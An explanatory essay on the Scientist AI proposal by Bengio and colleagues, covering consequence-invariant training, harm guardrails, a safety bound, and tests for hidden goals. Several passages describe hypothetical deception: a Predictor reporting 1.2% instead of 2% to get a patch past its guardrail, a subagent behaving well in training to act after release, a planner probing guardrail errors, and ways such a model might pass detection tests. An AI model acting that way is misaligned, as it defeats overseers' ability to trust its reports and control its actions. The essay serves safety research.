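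Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states its product is safe. Suppose that 70% of such products are safe, and that companies claim safety for 95% of safe products and 80% of unsafe ones. A model that imitated companies would call a product safe 90.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8). The probability that the product *is* safe, given the company's statement, is about 73% ((0.7 × 0.95) / 0.905). A user who asks whether the product is safe, in the format reserved for facts, should get 73%.

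This 73% is a *posterior*, a probability updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. The Predictor's training target is the posterior given its whole dataset, D:

target(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

P₀ is the *prior*, the probabilities before any data. The training error must be zero if the Predictor gives exactly the target probabilities, and greater than zero otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates those probabilities. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor or the computing power is insufficient.

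*Consequence-invariant training* forbids engineers from rewarding, ranking or selecting a Predictor based on the effects of its answers. They may penalise it for misjudging how likely a drug is to cause harm, but not for harm that follows when a doctor relies on the answer. They may use outcomes observed after release only as new records for a later training run.

The formal definition uses symmetry. If swapping possible futures changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped version alike. In an example from the paper, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and if the published probability of a step to the right is between ¼ and ¾, it becomes the true probability. A Predictor could steer the marker to +5 by publishing ¾ whenever the marker was below 5 and ¼ whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

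Mirroring the number line swaps left and right without making either more probable. A Predictor that respects this symmetry and publishes ¾ at −3 must publish ¼ at +3, whereas steering to +5 would require ¾ at both. The symmetry doesn't exclude every goal, since a Predictor could still steer to zero, a rule that mirroring leaves unchanged. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will make asymmetric errors. They leave open exactly how the symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

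Publishing an answer can affect the world, so the Predictor has to treat published answers as interventions. It estimates what would happen if the system published a given figure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had instead suggested making forecasts about an imagined world in which the AI didn't exist or had no influence.

A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. If several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the bank run, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. The published forecast is then a control signal, because the scaffold chose it for its effect, but people can inspect the rule it used.

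The scaffold also contains a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would increase the chance of some specified harm. The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and blocks the answer or action if the increase reaches a threshold, α. Suppose an AI agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor puts the chance of harm at 2% with the patch and 1% without it. The log-odds rise by 0.70, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 blocks the patch. If the Predictor had put the chance with the patch at 1.2%, the rise would have been 0.18 and the guardrail would have allowed the patch.

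### What the bound proves

Training only approximates the posterior, so it could stop at a Predictor that makes harmful errors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell and C_bad are both defined using *loss bands*, which are groups of Predictors with about the same training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1 and provides no protection.

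The definitions of C_bad and R_shell imply that, after training, the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall share is a weighted average of the shares in the bands, so the same limit applies to it. This proof doesn't use consequence-invariant training, which matters only as a reason to expect C_bad to be small.

| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
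| The exact posterior satisfies the symmetry | Proved within the model |
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad | Proved |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the number of errors that would have to fit together |
| A guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe enough over the whole deployment | Assumed |
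| The network learns the difference between facts and claims, even where it has seen few facts | Assumed, but testable |

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to allow such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

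Independence is doubtful, because a single fault could cause all the errors at once. If one network in a thousand underestimated every harm that builds up slowly, the share would be about one in a thousand. The paper's appendix allows for this kind of problem, noting that the rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training error.

Rarity among random networks also offers little protection if training selects for the rare behaviour. Bengio estimates that random play would find a winning line in Go with a probability of about 10^−200, yet reinforcement learning has produced programs that beat the best human players. The argument therefore depends on C_bad and on whether training really has no signal that favours dangerous Predictors.

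Neither term can be calculated in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by searching a narrow loss band and finding many dangerous Predictors, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't confirm the claim. To investigate C_bad, Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing Predictors with equal training error and checking whether the dangerous ones differ from the rest in anything that affects training, such as gradient size.

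The bound also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or harms that the posterior doesn't predict. Bengio says in the interview that the guarantees require training a network from scratch, so a company that fine-tuned an existing language model this way would lose them.

### Classifications that become chess moves

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which it doesn't count as goal-directed. In an online comment on the paper, Raymond D objects that one could train a network only to classify chess moves by quality. The network would become a player, with no change inside it, as soon as someone treated its outputs as moves.

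The hand test supports this objection. If a program always plays the move with the highest rating, forcing up the rating of a bad move makes the program play that move. The ratings are therefore control signals, even if they also accurately forecast how good each move is.

A defender can reply that the way engineers trained the network still matters. Training on the results of the network's own games rewards ratings that lead to wins, while training on a fixed list of rated moves does not. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it depends on outcomes, measures them over longer periods, and lets the system's outputs affect its reward through a larger part of the world. Raymond D accepts that training methods fall on such a spectrum, but thinks people could easily turn an oracle into an agent by accident.

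The objection refutes any argument that a whole system is safe because one part only predicts. It is weaker against Bengio and colleagues, who make their claim about the Predictor alone and accept that the system around it may be an agent. But their reply depends on where the training data come from. If a strong chess engine supplied the ratings, the classifier would learn the engine's estimates of what leads to winning, even though nobody rewarded the classifier for winning.

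### Goals inside an accurate predictor

A network could contain a process that pursues a goal even if nobody trained it to. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter answer several arguments of this kind about networks that learn to imitate people. One is that a *subagent*, their term for whatever decides what a predictor computes next, could try to take control of the world to make the predictor more accurate.

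They reply that the subagent would first have to believe that its choices affect the world. In its experience, each choice has changed only the course of a calculation that ends with a prediction. The simplest model that fits this experience includes no effect on the outside world, so the subagent has no reason to adopt a more complicated one.

A subagent that predicts people may have to understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this understanding covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the subagent must also work out what would follow from the actions it doesn't take. That requires an additional rule linking each possible choice to a change in one particular computer, and the subagent has never needed such a rule.

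Another argument is that a network that can imitate human planning must contain a planner. It may well contain one, but a plan has no effect until something carries it out. Suppose the planner works out which emails would get a factory built, and the rest of the network uses this plan only to predict what a person would write. Nobody sends the emails, so the plan is just part of a prediction. It would be a command if the planner's output went to an email program.

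Cohen and Hutter also consider a subagent that predicts well during training so that it can pursue its own goal after release. Some other part of the network would have to do the actual predicting during training, and the subagent would help only by not interfering. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the subagent with something simpler or put its part of the network to better use. They don't regard this argument as conclusive.

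These replies don't transfer fully to Scientist AI. Cohen and Hutter argue partly that a good imitation of a human wouldn't take over the world because no human ever has, but Scientist AI isn't supposed to imitate humans. It must also learn what happens when the system publishes a given answer, which supplies much of the link between output and world that Cohen and Hutter's subagent lacked. A subagent inside the Predictor would still have to connect its own choices to the published answers, but this is a smaller step.

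Bengio and colleagues rely instead on rarity and on the training error. They accept that the posterior may include models of malicious people, since a good theory of the world has to include them. But if the evidence pointed to a hidden malicious agent, an honest Predictor would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would block more. To make the guardrail block less, a subagent would have to lower many estimates below what the evidence supports, which would increase the training error on those questions.

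### Beliefs that never reach the answer

This defence works only if training checks the questions on which the subagent would cheat. It also raises the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a system to report what it has worked out internally. A network trained on human text may answer as a person would, even if part of it represents the truth. This is hard to fix by training on correct answers, because for many important questions nobody has them.

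Scientist AI addresses part of the problem by using a separate format for facts and having the network explain its answers with statements in ordinary language. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and these probabilities determine the final answer. An explanation that only looks plausible should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements. Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution, because with enough data and computing power the Predictor's confident answers would be reliable, even though it might output "unknown" for something it could have worked out. A guardrail that blocks whenever the Predictor is unsure would then be safe. Bengio also can't completely rule out that the meaning of the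 statements will drift during training, so that "this is harmless" comes to mean something else.

The argument that a dishonest subagent would increase the training error also has a practical gap. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a question about society or software, so an outside investigator couldn't directly measure how far an answer departs from it and would need some other sign that the answer was dishonest.

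### Turning the predictor into an agent

The 2025 paper warned that bad actors could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal, then feeding back the result of each step. In the 2026 interview, Bengio presents a version of this with safeguards as the next stage of the research. The scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that each action achieves the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and choose actions on that basis.

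Such a system pursues goals, so its safety can't rest on the claim that it only predicts. Its safety depends on who sets the goals and on how reliable the guardrail remains when a planner searches for its mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. A planner that tries a thousand different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000), even if every estimate is a genuine prediction.

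Bengio proposes using the same network for planning and for the guardrail, and training it so that the planner avoids cases where the guardrail is unsure. He says similar mathematics can give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, but the 2026 paper covers only the Predictor and leaves the safety of agents built on it to future work.

### Testing a harm estimate chosen for its effect

Suppose the evidence supports a 2% chance of harm from the software patch, but the Predictor reports 1.2% so that the guardrail will let the patch through. The Predictor would then be an agent, even though everyone calls it a predictor. Some tests that work on other systems would not detect this.

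The hand test can't show whether the Predictor is honest, because forcing the estimate from 2% to 1.2% releases the patch either way. The guardrail turns every harm estimate into a control signal. What matters is whether the estimate's effect on the guardrail helped determine the estimate.

The Predictor's track record could reveal a consistent bias. A thousand patches, each given a 1.2% chance of causing a failure, should cause about 12 failures, and 20 would be suspicious. But if the Predictor lowered only a few crucial estimates, its overall record would still look good.

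A probe might read 2% from the hidden state while the Predictor outputs 1.2%. The mismatch would justify an investigation, but it wouldn't prove that the Predictor was hiding anything, because the probe might have computed the 2% itself.

A better test changes the effect of the estimate without changing the evidence about the patch. The investigator asks for the chance of harm *if someone installs the patch*, and varies the guardrail's threshold, which is given in the context. If the chance of harm without the patch is 1%, a threshold of α = 0.5 passes estimates up to about 1.6%, and α = 0.1 passes them only up to about 1.1%. An honest estimate should be 2% in both cases. An estimate chosen to get the patch installed should be below 1.6% in the first case and below 1.1% in the second. *Discovering Agents* uses the same logic when it changes the ice under the mouse.

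A language model's answer can shift when someone adds an irrelevant number to the question, so as a control the investigator should also state the threshold in cases where a person has already decided about the patch. An estimate chosen for its effect should change with the threshold only when the threshold decides whether the patch goes through. A dishonest Predictor could still pass this test. One that always reported 0.5% would get the patch through at either threshold, and one that recognised the test could answer honestly until it ended.

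Looking inside the network can make the test harder to evade. An honest Predictor may well contain a signal for "the guardrail will block this", since it has to forecast the effects of its own answers. Finding that signal with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network is dishonest. The investigator should replace the signal with the same one from a run in which the guardrail would allow the patch, keeping it at its natural strength. If the Predictor is honest, its estimate of the chance of harm from an *installed* patch shouldn't change. If the estimate rises towards 2%, the network was probably lowering it to avoid being blocked.

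A signal that reveals what a system represents is often a poor means of changing its behavior, and another signal may do the same job. If replacing one signal has no effect, the Predictor could therefore still have a hidden aim. Investigators could also look for coordination between answers, since Bengio and colleagues expect serious harm to require many errors that fit together. Just as the "rabbit" signal shaped the words before the rhyme, a hidden aim should lower the harm estimates for actions that lead to it, even if those actions concern unrelated subjects such as patches, payments and staff rotas. An ordinary blind spot about software would instead affect estimates for patches in general, whether or not they served the aim.

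The Predictor's training history also matters. If a company kept whichever version delayed the fewest of its customers' projects, it would have favoured versions that gave low estimates of harm.

### Mistaking someone else's goal for the model's own

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and read a prediction as a plan. To forecast a thief's actions well, a Predictor has to represent what the thief wants. If investigators ask it what a thief will do next and a probe finds a signal for "steal the password", they might wrongly conclude that the network itself plans to steal it. Lu and Bengio describe the marking of claims as a way for the Predictor to assess people's goals without adopting them.

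Steering can make this mistake worse. If the investigators strengthen the signal, the Predictor gives theft a higher probability. Only its forecast about the thief has changed, but the result looks like proof that the signal controls the network's behaviour.

A predictor can show the flexibility that usually indicates a goal without having that goal. If the investigators add that the thief's first route to the password is closed, the Predictor may forecast a different route, because a determined thief would try one. Similarly, the monkeys' brains seemed to simulate an eye movement that the monkeys did not make.

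The investigators can instead test whose behaviour the signal affects. If they replace the thief in the question with a night watchman, the signal should disappear from an honest Predictor. They can also add the signal while the Predictor answers an unrelated question, such as whether to grant a program access to the password file. If the Predictor then gives a lower estimate of the risk, the signal is influencing the network's own answers in a way that would help a theft. If only the answers about the thief change, the goal probably belongs to the thief.

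The distinction is harder to draw for a language model that writes as an assistant. The model's forecast of what the assistant would do next determines what the model does, so if it represents the assistant as wanting to steal a password, that representation can help cause the theft. Once the model can send emails or run programs, the goal can do harm even if it is described as a character's.

A signal that starts as a prediction can also become a control signal. Raymond D suggests that a model trained to predict deceptive agents might apply what it has learned to itself. Training can give an existing signal a new effect, as happened with the backtracking signal. Investigators who have shown that a goal belongs to someone in the text would therefore need to repeat their tests after any further training, especially reinforcement learning.

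Developers who miss a hidden aim in a guardrail may trust it while it works against them. If they instead mistake its knowledge of thieves for a wish to steal, they may train that knowledge away, which would make the guardrail worse at recognising theft.
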